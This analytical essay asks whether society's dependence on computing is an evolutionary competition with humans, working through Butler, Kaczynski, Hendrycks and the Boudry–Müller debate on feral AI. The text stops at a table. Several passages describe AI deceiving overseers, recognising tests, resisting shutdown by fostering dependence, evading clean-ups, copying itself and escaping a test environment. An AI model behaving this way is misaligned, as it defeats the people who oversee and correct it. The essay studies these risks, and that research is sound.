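# Is society's growing dependence on computing systems an evolutionary competition with humans?

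## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Computing systems (computers, networks, software and the AI systems that run on them) now do much of the work that people once did by hand or in their heads, and few people could live as they do now without them. Some writers see this reliance as an evolutionary process in which people are creating a rival that will eventually replace them. The idea is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter to the editor from "Cellarius", the pseudonym of Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in his twenties who had recently read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*.

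### Butler's argument and his own replies to it

Butler begins *Darwin Among the Machines* by arguing that all machines descend from simple forms such as the lever and the wedge, and that they have changed much faster than animals and plants. Watches, he says, descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks extinct. Machines also keep useless remnants of older parts, as animals do. His example is the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which is left over from the broad flat foot that once kept the hot pipe off the table.

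Butler next argues that people serve machines. They fuel engines, repair them and build new ones, and they keep increasing the machines' power to regulate themselves, which Butler expects to do for machines what intellect did for humanity. Each day more people spend their working lives tending machinery, so people, he writes, grow more subservient to it. He concludes directly from this that the machines will one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants", and that only the date is uncertain. He calls for every machine to be destroyed. If anyone objects that society can no longer do without them, Butler takes the objection as proof that the servitude has already begun.

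Butler's last step assumes that if people cannot give something up, they have lost to it. Later versions of the claim rely on the same assumption, which would also mean that people lost to fire and bread long ago.

Butler also concedes that machines would need people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. They would therefore treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, and people would "probably" be better off tame than they are wild. "Each race is dependent upon the other for innumerable benefits," he writes, and if humanity vanished, the machines would fare as badly as the British would if they lost all their animals and foreign trade at once. The rivalry is odd because the machines rise above people in rank, but nowhere in the letter do they take food, land or fuel that people need. Butler also remarks in passing that usefulness to people has shaped machines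 in place of natural selection, which makes them something like a breed of cattle.

The concession, though, holds only until machines develop "reproductive organs" of their own. Once they could build, fuel and mend themselves, the reason Butler gives for kind treatment would no longer apply, and he offers no other.

Two years later Butler rejected this whole picture in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, a tipsy late-night study), which *The Press* ran on 29 July 1865 and his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) reprints. The essay corrects "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself. He now argues that machines are extra human limbs, and that it is a mistake to treat them as animals and expect them to triumph. In his account, an early ape picked up a stick, which helped it to walk upright, and from then on the human body grew by adding parts outside its own skin, such as a spade, an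 umbrella, or a pocket-book for a memory. He describes a railway train as a foot that five hundred people can own at once. Natural selection still operates in this version, but it works on people together with their tools, so the contest that interests Butler here is among people. He suggests, half seriously, that the main varieties of the human race are now the rich and the poor, since a rich man can attach so many more limbs.

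If that is right, asking whether people compete with their machines makes no more sense than asking whether they compete with their hands. Dependence could still be harmful. Butler later gave the extra-limb theory to a character in a novel, who worried that machines would even out people's powers and so reduce the competition among them. The physically weak would then survive and pass on their weakness, and the human body might eventually shrink to a useless remnant.

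The novel was *Erewhon* (1872), a satire set in a country whose people have destroyed their machinery after reading a treatise against it. Butler devotes three chapters to the treatise. In *The Book of the Machines*, its fictional writer explains that he fears the speed at which machines are becoming something else, not any existing machine. In the following chapter, *The Machines*, he argues that if people were left with only their bare bodies, without a knife, a rag of clothing, any machine-made food or any knowledge of mechanics, the race would be "extinct in six weeks", except for a few miserable stragglers. Because this thought experiment removes every tool at once, along with the knowledge of how to make more, it tests how far people depend on technology as a whole but not on any one kind.

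He makes a better argument in the last of the three chapters, again under the heading *The Machines*, where he imagines losing only steam power. Because steam has let the population grow, suddenly losing it would leave people worse off than they were before steam, with far too many mouths to feed, as if their numbers had doubled overnight. This is a good argument about dependence, but it is also an argument against rivalry, because it assumes that steam engines raised the number of people alive.

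The treatise also answers the objection that machines cannot breed. The author replies that red clover has a reproductive system even though it needs the bumblebee to breed. The bee is part of that system, and people may be part of the machines' system in the same way. The author also says that machines have "got man to do their struggling for them" in the struggle that improves a species, because anyone who neglects the better machine falls behind the people who adopt it. This is the treatise's most lasting idea, and the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has built a present-day argument on this sort of rivalry between companies and between states.

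In a letter to Darwin on 11 May 1872, Butler called the idea that machines will supplant humanity an "obviously absurd theory". He said he had first worked it out "for mere fun", then put it in *Erewhon* to show what absurd propositions a writer can defend with a little ingenuity and some departure from scientific method. His target was the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler, who had defended religion by analogy with nature. A month later, in the *Preface to Second Edition*, he described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and regretted that reviewers had read them as mockery of Darwin.

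The disavowal does not quite settle what Butler meant. He admired Darwin and had good reason to reassure him, and he returned to the same joke in 1863, 1865 and 1872, which suggests that he had some interest in it beyond the joke. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter from a history of ideas about self-reproducing machines, reports that commentators still disagree on whether he meant to support Darwin's theory or to criticise it. Whatever he meant, his diagnosis of the method is useful. In the 1863 letter he says that the word "feeding", applied to an engine, shows that people already recognise it as a living thing. The word does not show this. It implies a conclusion that nobody has argued for, and words such as "evolve", "compete" and "parasite" can do the same when writers apply them to software.

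Others had similar ideas. In 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray had described how a primitive boat would branch into scows, skiffs and sloops, "if boats could engender". By about 1867 the future economist Alfred Marshall was describing a thinking machine that builds others like itself, with small accidental differences, so that those best at finding fuel run longest. Both men saw that the comparison with evolution requires copying with variation. Butler's steam engines lacked this, unless one counts the factory as part of how they reproduce.

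### Two modern versions

The best-known recent version of the claim came from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed three people with bombs in a seventeen-year campaign against industrial society. The *Washington Post* published his manifesto in September 1995, as *Tidings of Joy (NOT)* records. A passage from it reached a much wider public when Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy had come across the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and found some merit in the reasoning before he turned the page and learned who had written it.

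Kaczynski supposes that engineers succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can. He expects people to let the machines make more decisions because the results are better, without the machines seizing power or people deciding to hand it over. Society also grows more complex, until no one can understand the decisions that keep it running. The machines are then in effective control, and people cannot switch them off because "turning them off would amount to suicide". If people keep control instead, he expects a small elite to run the large systems and no longer need everyone else's labour. The elite may kill the rest, reduce their birth rate, or keep them like domestic animals.

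Kaczynski describes dependence on decisions that people can no longer check. A common reply is that dependence on technology is not new. Ryan Sayre Patrico, in First Things' *The Attack of the Machines*, observes that people have depended on technology for survival ever since they planted their first seeds and picked up their first club. That is true, but a farmer who depends on a plough still decides where to plough and can see whether the job went well. Whether people now depend on decisions they can't check is an empirical question, and the long history of depending on tools does not settle it. Kaczynski's argument does not involve evolution or competition, because the machines in it do not reproduce and take nothing that people need.

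Those ingredients come from the biologists Michael Gillings and Darrell Kemp and from Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar who measures the world's stock of digital data. Their paper *Information in the Biosphere* (2016) places computing in a series of changes in how life stores and copies information: from RNA to DNA, from single cells to many-celled bodies, and from genes to language and culture. They argue that digital information belongs in this series because it copies itself almost without error, it varies, mostly because people edit it on purpose, and some items spread more than others. For example, a video gains a copy with each download, while most social media posts are never copied.

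They estimate its growth. The world stored about 5 × 10²¹ bytes in 2014, some 500 times what it would take to record the genome of every living person. All the DNA in all the cells on Earth comes to about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes. Digital storage would match that total in about 110 years if it kept growing at 38 per cent a year, the top of their 30 to 38 per cent range, or in about 135 years at 30 per cent. These figures are not evidence of competition between digital storage and living things, because they only compare amounts of information, and storing a byte on a disk takes nothing from a cell.

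Gillings and colleagues call the relation between the human and digital worlds a symbiosis, which in biology means any close and lasting association between two unlike organisms, whether it helps both or harms one. They write that every symbiosis leaves room for exploitation and cheating, so the two might come into conflict, but they might also merge into a larger organism with little conflict inside it. The same three authors gave a more alarming account to general readers in Business Insider Australia's *Digital progress is starting to look like evolution in nature*, where they suggest that the digital world might out-compete people, that the merger has passed "the point of no return", and that any symbiosis can turn parasitic. They base this warning on what happens in nature generally, and do not measure whether people are doing better or worse out of the arrangement. Their journal article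 also weakens the case for competition with humans, because it says that digital replicators compete to be copied and that any rivalry they have over resources is not quite like that of animals and plants, although they do need electricity.

The journal article is firmer on dependence, describing it as "often life-sustaining". Hilbert goes further in UC Davis' *Our Cyborg Future*, where he puts human dependence on technology at 100 per cent and invites doubters to turn off their phones for a year. He grants that they might well survive. They would lose their place in modern society, which is serious but different from losing their lives.

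### The terms

Much of the disagreement so far comes from words that people use sometimes in a technical sense and sometimes loosely. Biologists define most of these words fairly precisely.

**Natural selection** is a change in a population whose members vary, pass on their traits, and leave different numbers of copies because of those traits. The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out these three conditions in 1970. Butler had illustrated the process in a dialogue that *The Press* printed in December 1862. Settlers bring cats to New Zealand, and the cats multiply until they have eaten nearly all the quail. Famine then kills the weaker and less cunning cats, and the survivors' kittens take after their parents. All three conditions have to hold. If every cat hunts equally well, famine kills at random. If kittens do not inherit hunting skill, each generation starts again from the same mix. If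 good and bad hunters raise equal numbers of kittens, the skill does not spread.

**Fitness** is the number of copies or offspring that a variant tends to leave compared with its rivals. On a lawn that somebody mows every week, a dandelion that flowers close to the ground leaves more seed than a tall one, because the blades pass over it. Let *p* be the share of short plants and *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ the average number of surviving offspring that a short and a tall plant leave. If offspring resemble their parents, the share of short plants in the next generation is

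$$p' = \frac{p\,w_s}{p\,w_s + (1-p)\,w_t}.$$

If short and tall dandelions start in equal numbers, and each short plant leaves two offspring while each tall plant leaves one, the share of short plants rises from one half to two thirds after one generation and four fifths after two. Fitness measures reproductive success, not quality in any other sense. In an unmown meadow, where neighbouring grass shades out low plants, tall dandelions might well do better.

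**Competition** is a relation in which each party lowers the other's growth or survival, usually because both use something in short supply. For example, two tomato plants in one small pot stunt each other's growth. People also use the word more broadly, as when they say a chess program competes with a grandmaster, even though losing to it may not harm the grandmaster's health or finances.

A **limiting resource** is one whose shortage keeps a population or an economy from growing. If a baker has sacks of flour but only two eggs, the eggs limit how many cakes he can make, and more flour will not help. Two bakers who share that kitchen compete for the eggs but not for the flour. Likewise, people and computing systems compete for a resource only if they both use it and it is limiting.

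In **mutualism**, each party raises the other's growth or survival. Butler's clover and bumblebee are a fair example, since the bee gets food and the clover gets pollinated. In **parasitism**, one party gains and the other loses while they live together, as when head lice feed on a child. Ecologists can write all these effects as positive or negative terms in an equation for population growth, and each relation's name stands for a particular combination of signs.

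**Dependence** is how much one party would lose if the other were removed. It is total, or "obligate", when that party could not survive alone. A commuter whose car breaks down loses an hour, while a patient with kidney failure who loses access to dialysis dies. Dependence can also be one-way. Lice cannot live without the child they feed on, but the child would be better off without them.

The steam-power passage in *Erewhon* illustrates the difference between the loss from suddenly removing a technology and the benefit compared with never having had it. A borrower who lives from one high-interest loan to the next would be in trouble if the lender closed tomorrow, but might still have been better off had the lender never opened. Heavy dependence today therefore does not show whether the relation is good or bad, though a reader of Butler's letter could mistakenly conclude from dependence alone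 that it is bad.

### Four questions in one claim

With the terms fixed, the claim that growing dependence on computing systems is an evolutionary competition comes apart into four questions.

1. Do people depend on computing systems?
2. Do those systems evolve by natural selection?
3. Do people and computing systems draw on the same scarce resources, so that one's gain is the other's loss?
4. If people lost such a contest, what would they lose: income, influence or their lives?

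Writers often use the word "displacement" for several different outcomes. It means only the loss of a place once held, so it covers a clerk whose job goes to a program, an electorate whose votes stop mattering, and a species that dies out. There is little reason to expect the same evidence to bear on all three.

A yes to one question on the list does not imply a yes to the next. People depend totally on sunlight, but the sun has no offspring, so depending on something does not mean that it evolved by natural selection. Two species can evolve by natural selection and depend on each other without competing. Clover and bumblebees both evolve this way and need each other, but clover lives on light, water and minerals while bees live on nectar and pollen, and more of one generally means more of the other.

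An example from the roboticist Hans Moravec, which Joy quotes alongside Kaczynski, shows how the same competition can lead to different outcomes. Moravec imagines robot industries bidding against each other for matter, energy and space, driving prices so high that people can no longer afford the necessities of life. Unlike the earlier versions of the claim, this one names the scarce resources. But in the same passage Moravec allows that governments could tax the robots' output and support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. The competition for resources is the same in both cases. Whether people die or lose only their market income and live very well depends on who collects taxes and for whom.

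A no to one question doesn't imply a no to the others either, so it is less reassuring than it might seem. Moravec compares people with the marsupials of South America, which on his account died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. Those marsupials had never depended on the newcomers. His robots could price people out of energy without having evolved by natural selection, since a data centre can outbid a town for electricity if its owner is richer. In Kaczynski's story, people lose their influence over their own affairs without anything evolving or running short.

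## Whether computing systems evolve by natural selection

Most writers on the dangers of AI leave out evolution and argue from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to preserve itself and gather resources. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry finds the omission strange, because natural selection has a proven record of producing selfish and aggressive creatures and works in computers as well as in cells. Hendrycks is the main exception. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that evolution could make AI systems selfish even if nobody designs them to be.

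### Hendrycks's argument

The argument has four steps.

1. AI systems differ from one another, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. These are Lewontin's three conditions, so natural selection applies.
2. Companies and armed forces compete, so they adopt whichever AI works best, hand it more decisions and economise on safety. Selection then becomes a major force in shaping AI.
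3. Natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore behave selfishly, and people will lose by it.

Hendrycks expects many specialised systems rather than one, because a household, a company and an army want different things. He says inheritance requires only that new systems resemble earlier ones. Developers can produce that resemblance by copying a model outright, adjusting an old one, reusing its training data or imitating a rival's product. He defines fitness as the degree to which a system propagates, and counts a product's sales as one form of it.

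He illustrates the effect of competition with a story. A company starts by having people check its AI's work. After months without a correction, it drops the checks to save money, then replaces its detailed instructions with vague ones, and eventually gives the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose business to competitors. Some companies also give their AIs more ways to succeed by loosening the rules, for example from "don't break the law" to "don't get caught breaking the law".

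Hendrycks compares two game-playing programs as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, developed two decades later, learned by playing against itself and is stronger but harder to understand. The comparison shows developers trading transparency for performance, but AlphaZero has no more tendency than Deep Blue to resist being switched off, so it is not evidence of growing selfishness.

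In this argument, reliance on AI results from competition, because firms that delegate more do better. Reliance can also help a system last, because people will readily switch off a standalone program but hesitate to switch off one built into their daily operations. Hendrycks suggests that an AI could exploit this by making its operators depend on it for their success or their basic needs. Butler never gave dependence such a definite evolutionary role. However, a system can last without spreading. An old payroll program, for example, may survive for decades because replacing it is risky, yet leave no descendants.

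The rest of the argument concerns selection and would work without dependence, since programs that nobody relies on can also vary and spread.

Hendrycks calls a system's behaviour selfish if it increases the system's own propagation, often at the expense of others, regardless of intent. Lions that kill the cubs of rival males are selfish in this sense, and so is an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone without a job. The definition is broad enough to include a dictionary that sells well and drives another out of print, so the danger to people has to come from more specific traits, such as deceiving users, seeking power and preventing shutdown. Hendrycks expects these traits to spread because they make an agent more effective. He also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could stop the competition, and the selection with it.

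### Whose fitness market success measures

Market success can count as fitness only if someone specifies what is reproducing, because a company, its products and their code can have different fates. Hendrycks's example of web browsers shows this. Internet Explorer lost its users to better browsers, but Microsoft survived and in 2022 retired it in favour of Edge, which by then shared its underlying technology with Google's Chrome. Each installation of Edge therefore spread the technology in Chrome, even though Google may have lost a customer.

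An AI model's fitness could be the number of copies running, or the number of later models that developers build from it. A company cares about profit, and will retire a popular model if a cheaper one does the job. Users have different interests from both. A business may earn more by adopting the model, while a lonely person may spend more time with a flattering chatbot than is good for them. Hendrycks recognises that people can spread things that harm them, and gives the example of Nazism, which led millions of its adherents' countrymen to their deaths. But users' biological fitness is the number of children they have, which sales figures do not measure.

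Hendrycks's comparison of human and AI fitness has a similar problem. He points out that processors run a million or more times faster than neurons, that software copies itself exactly, and that an AI generation might take minutes where a human one takes decades. These are advantages in ability and speed of change, whereas fitness compares variants within one population. Houseflies are very fit despite their limited mental abilities. One could treat jobs as places that either a person or a program can fill, which is probably why Hendrycks takes automation as a sign that selection favours AIs over humans. But then employers do the selecting, and a clerk who is replaced loses an income but can still have children.

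There is a further difficulty even for selection among AI systems alone. Hendrycks supports the three conditions with the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}.$$

Here *z* is the amount of the trait in each variant, *w* is the number of successors the variant leaves, and Δ*z* is how far those successors differ from it on average. Bars denote population averages. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more successors. The second is the effect of any change during copying.

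Suppose one chatbot flatters its users in 60 per cent of conversations and another in 20 per cent. Users prefer the first, so developers base three new chatbots on it and only one on the second. If the copies are exact, the average rises from 40 to 50 per cent. But if the developers also retrain all four to flatter 20 percentage points less, the average drops to 30 per cent, although selection favours flattery just as strongly as before. Both cases meet Lewontin's conditions, so those conditions are not enough to predict whether AI will become more selfish. That depends partly on how developers change the copies, and they can change them much more than a mutation usually does.

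### The comparison with dog breeding

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that it must produce selfish systems. They draw on the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who holds that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. He says populations differ in how faithfully their members are copied, whether small changes in design cause small changes in success, and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck. A typical animal population scores high on all three. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they copy themselves but have no source of variation. An empire is also marginal because it can outgrow its neighbours without producing offspring.

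Boudry and Friederich think AI also differs from typical natural selection. Developers borrow features from competitors, which tangles the lines of descent, and they sometimes redesign a system from scratch instead of altering it slightly. The borrowing is not very reassuring, though. Bacteria also take genes from unrelated lineages, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) points out that this lets them acquire resistance to antibiotics without waiting for the right mutation.

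Boudry and Friederich's more important consideration is foresight. Engineers can often predict what a change will do, and they decide which systems to keep. Boudry and Friederich put more weight on the decision about what to keep, because someone with a purpose can choose among the results even if the variation is random.

Dog breeders bred from obedient animals and killed the ones that attacked people, or at least kept them from breeding. The dogs varied, passed on their temperaments and left different numbers of puppies, so all of Lewontin's conditions held, and many breeds became the opposite of selfish. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. House cats barely qualify because most choose their own mates. Current AI qualifies easily. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release; GPT-5 did not come from competition among slightly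 different copies of GPT-4.

A domesticated animal or AI system can still be dangerous, because the outcome of domestication depends on what the breeder wants. Some breeders wanted aggressive dogs and got them, and an army that selects AI for its ability to kill would be domesticating it too.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. He uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that AI meets the conditions for natural selection, but then predicts selfishness from the record of wild animals, which no one breeds. Hendrycks had defended ignoring this difference because it has little theoretical importance in biology. That is fair as a matter of definition, but the difference matters a great deal for predicting traits, and Boudry and Friederich are right on this point. Computer scientists draw the same distinction.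 *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) classes evolutionary algorithms, in which a programmer's scoring rule determines the survivors, as artificial selection. It reserves natural selection for programs that copy themselves for as long as they survive.

Competition might still force breeders to choose badly. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying and nuclear power both became safer, even as airlines competed for passengers. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. But passengers die if the airline they choose is careless, whereas a company may be delighted with an AI that cheats somebody else on its behalf. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors because it has so many uses and engineers understand it so poorly. They deny that this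 makes selection blind, since breeders managed for thousands of years without genetics. Those breeders did have accidents, such as poisonous potatoes.

Boudry and Friederich also consider the argument that an AI might notice how people are selecting it and hide its real aims. They call this close to circular, because a system would need selfish aims before it had any reason to hide them. For the process to count as Darwinian, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish without the designers ever noticing and selecting against the trait.

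Something like this can happen without aims, as it has with a weed. Barnyard grass in Asian rice fields has come to look remarkably like rice because farmers weeding by hand pulled up the plants they could recognise. The farmers had foresight and wanted the grass gone, but they still selected for a better mimic. Boudry and Friederich could fairly answer that nobody domesticated barnyard grass. But a bad trait in a model is in a similar position to the weed if developers can remove only what their tests detect.

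Boudry and Friederich's main concession is that AI systems would have "gone feral", like farm animals that escape and breed on their own, if they copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing time and money. They agree with Hendrycks that many generations of this would probably produce systems that seek dominance and resist being switched off, and that this would gravely endanger human societies. Someone might set up such a competition deliberately, or release such systems by mistake.

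They do not think every AI outside human control would evolve blindly. A very intelligent system might plan its own successors, and they see no reason why it would leave this to natural selection. This may be right about evolution, but it should not reassure anyone about people's place in the world, because even excellent planning by such a system would not necessarily benefit people.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

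In *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, make a more cautious version of Hendrycks's case. They warn that AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution "may soon emerge". They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. These scenarios correspond closely to Boudry and Friederich's domesticated and feral AI, but the two camps disagree about how securely people hold the role of breeder.

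In the ecosystem scenario, Müller and colleagues expect cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, which they say arise reliably even among very simple self-copying programs, such as those in the digital world Tierra. Such behavior does not require great intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without a brain. The statement adds that AI and people share resources, so an efficient self-copier would eventually divert some that people need to live. Besides evolution, that conclusion requires the shared resources to be scarce enough to limit both AI and people.

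The authors distrust the comparison with dogs mainly because AI developers select for intelligence. Farmers chose animals and plants for their coats, milk or sugar, traits that did not make them harder to control. People control animals largely because people are more intelligent, and AI developers are working to make their systems as intelligent as people.

Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs have long surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. He thinks a wish to dominate does not come with intelligence, and that either somebody has to program it or thousands of generations of blind selection have to produce it.

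Chess is a poor test of Müller and colleagues' point about the breeder's ability to prevent trouble, because a program can play brilliantly without any information about people, computers or itself. Developers now select for skills such as writing software, which a system could also use to get around its controls. That matters for the breeder's ability to prevent trouble even though, as Boudry rightly says, a system with such a skill may not want to use it that way.

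They also warn that any imperfect attempt to eradicate evolving AI will select for versions that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. This can happen very quickly. If one program in a thousand has a trait that lets it survive a clean-up half the time, and the clean-up destroys 99 per cent of the rest, each round multiplies the ratio of evaders to others by 50. If the survivors copy themselves back to the original population size between rounds, evaders make up about 5 per cent of the population after one round, 71 per cent after two and 99 per cent after three. The reasoning applies only to programs that keep copying themselves with their traits intact, so it does not apply when a company deletes a faulty model from its own servers.

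Boudry accepts the point about resistance and thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without catastrophe. He notes that parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He mentions early humans as an exception, since they drove several species of large animals to extinction, and attributes this to their unique intelligence. This is the case that worries Hendrycks. Boudry answers that feral AI would face well-behaved AI working for people, so the contest would be less one-sided. This hope is reasonable, but it makes people dependent on some AI systems for protection against others.

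A reader commenting on Boudry's essay suggested another reason for optimism. Feral dogs remain much friendlier than wolves because they are descended from pets, and escaped AI might likewise keep much of the docility that people had selected for. It is hard to say how long that docility would last, but it could disappear quickly if Hendrycks is right about the speed of AI generations.

### The exchange of July 2026

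PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's objections as a letter, together with a short answer, *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2 July 2026). Boudry then continued the argument on his own site.

One dispute is about who selects the traits of AI models, as a breeder does with animals. In their original paper, as Boudry quotes it, Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, so anyone can copy and alter the model. A company may select for docility, but a platform that uses the model may select for holding people's attention, and a criminal may select for skill at attacking computers. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than animal husbandry.

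Boudry answers that domestication never had central control. Thousands of farmers and dog owners shaped medieval crops and dog breeds, often without realising it. If a criminal selects a model for its skill in attacking computers, the model still serves a human purpose, just as cigarettes became more addictive because tobacco companies wanted to sell them. Boudry adds that people with different aims will breed AI in different directions, making AI systems less likely to converge on one selfish type.

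He is right that having many breeders doesn't make selection blind. But he doesn't answer the other part of the objection, that no one breeder can guarantee the result. A company that has published a model's weights can't decide who will copy it next. Breeders with different aims can also select for the same trait. People bred sheepdogs, lapdogs and guard dogs for different purposes, but nearly all of these dogs tolerate their owners because nearly every owner wanted that. Similarly, if most users of AI reward flattery, it could spread through models that have little else in common.

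The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deception, whether it comes from evolution or ordinary training, gives AI leverage over people, which a system might use to gain the ability to copy itself with variations. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, denies that current AI has any interests for deception to serve. A moth with deceptive wing markings has no conscious aim, but the markings serve its genes' interests by affecting how common those genes become. He says that a deployed language model has no such interests, and that its apparent deception is usually a continuation of the human stories it learned from. He cites the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who notes that developers select among parameters, designs and training procedures, not among whole systems struggling to survive.

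Drexler usefully identifies what has successors, but the feedback remains. If users prefer a model that misleads them pleasantly, its developer has a reason to reuse the training procedure that produced it. Boudry's own earlier essay describes feedback in the other direction, where AI companies notice deceptive behaviour and retrain their models to remove it. He presents this as domestication working properly, and it probably is for deception that companies notice. But they cannot retrain away deception they miss, so whether a deceptive trait survives does depend on how well it deceives.

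In their reply, Müller and colleagues say that people will inevitably judge complex AI by its "phenotype", meaning its outward behaviour. Tests of behaviour can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that until recently every breeder also relied on phenotype, since nobody could inspect a dog's genes.

However, a breeder who misjudges a dog has one dangerous dog, while a misjudged model may be used a million times a day. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 300 failures. This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, but a model that can recognise a test might not.

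In discussing how near the danger is, Müller and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They say this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", although it could open the way to the ecosystem scenario. A reader commenting on Boudry's second essay raised another incident, in which AI agents running on OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This is serious evidence about control, but it would also be evidence of natural selection only if the agents had left copies that differed in their ability to spread and passed that difference on.

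Much of the remaining disagreement is about precaution. Müller and colleagues invoke the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that policy should address the worst outcome in the range of expert opinion, which includes the collapse of human society. They also find it alarming that their own intuitions agree with Hendrycks's, a slightly awkward argument given that their reply's subtitle describes the threat as too grave to leave to intuition.

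Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. He blames it for keeping Golden Rice from children who went blind for lack of vitamin A, and for the suspension of a COVID vaccine over blood clots that the disease itself caused more often. He is willing to consider a narrower rule for catastrophic and irreversible risks. He also supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents, so the two sides are closer in practice than they sound. The case for precaution concerns what to do under uncertainty, so even a strong case doesn't make it more likely that AI is about to evolve by itself.

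The same confusion between warning and evidence affects the dispute between Boudry and Müller and colleagues over the phrase "Wuhan moment". The Royal Flemish Academy's press release about the paper (KVAB, 2026) uses the phrase for a point at which AI agents accidentally endanger the world and people can no longer stop them quickly. Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage that had been selected for spreading in the wild over a very long time, and that AI has no such history. Müller and colleagues answered that they had meant that people knew the possible routes to a new pandemic and could have regulated them better. Boudry doubts that anyone knew them all. His original objection holds on the narrower question of evolution, where Müller and colleagues agree that AI may be only at the first steps.

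### How to tell when breeding has become natural selection

By Lewontin's conditions alone, AI already evolves by natural selection, but so do poodles, which people breed selectively. If the term means selection that nobody directs, the case is much weaker, because people still decide which of the important systems to build, copy and withdraw. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, written from a geneticist's perspective, argues that for evolutionary succession, computers would have to replicate completely without human intervention and keep getting better at it. Open Forum also expresses doubt that current trends amount to a major transition, the biologists' term for a rare change in what evolves, such as the step from single cells to many-celled bodies. AI systems are becoming more complex and working in teams, but comparable changes happen on a smaller scale in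 ordinary evolution.

Between the poodle and the bacterium there is a good deal of room, and Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask how a regulator would know that a system had moved too far. Their letter to PNAS, published on 10 July, proposes an "evolvability risk assessment" that looks for five things:

- the system can start new copies of itself;
- prompts, memories, tools or code persist in a form that later versions inherit;
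- something produces variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification;
- some versions do better than others, for example on benchmarks, in the market or at avoiding detection;
- the system can reach the outside world through browsers, cloud computing, robots or institutions.

They would tie the assessment to conditions for release. A system could not obtain cloud computing on its own or deploy itself without supervision. Developers would keep independent logs of risky actions, run shutdown tests they had specified in advance, and be able to revoke each variant.

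This approach is more practical than asking whether AI is "Darwinian", but the thresholds are mostly prohibitions, and the letter does not specify how much variation or inheritance is too much. An ordinary commercial chatbot with saved memories, regular updates and web access might already have four of the five properties. It would then differ from a feral system mainly in lacking the fifth, the ability to start its own copies.

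Rana and Singh's proposal for lineage records may be more valuable. Developers of high-impact systems would document the ancestry of their prompts, memories, tools, reward models and merged models. Researchers could then count how many successors the more and less deceptive versions of a system left, and use those counts to estimate the selection term in the Price equation rather than rely on analogies with dogs and bacteria.

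## How ecology separates dependence from competition

Lineage records might show that AI systems evolve by natural selection, but not whether people gain or lose by it. Ecologists approach that question by asking how one population affects the growth of another. This is separate from asking what would happen to the first population if the second disappeared, and a simple equation shows why.

### One equation with three outcomes

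Let *H* be the number of people and *M* the number of computing systems, both in arbitrary units. The number of people changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = H\,(r - aH + bM).$$

Here *r* is the growth rate per person when people are few and have no computing systems. Crowding lowers that rate by *a* for each additional person, and each computing system changes it by *b*. If *b* is negative, the systems hold people back, and if it is positive, they help. Suppose that *M* stays at 100 and *a* is 0.01. The population then settles where the bracket equals zero, at

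$$H^* = \frac{r + 100b}{0.01},$$

unless this number is zero or less, in which case people die out.

| Relation | *r* | *b* | People with the systems | People without them |
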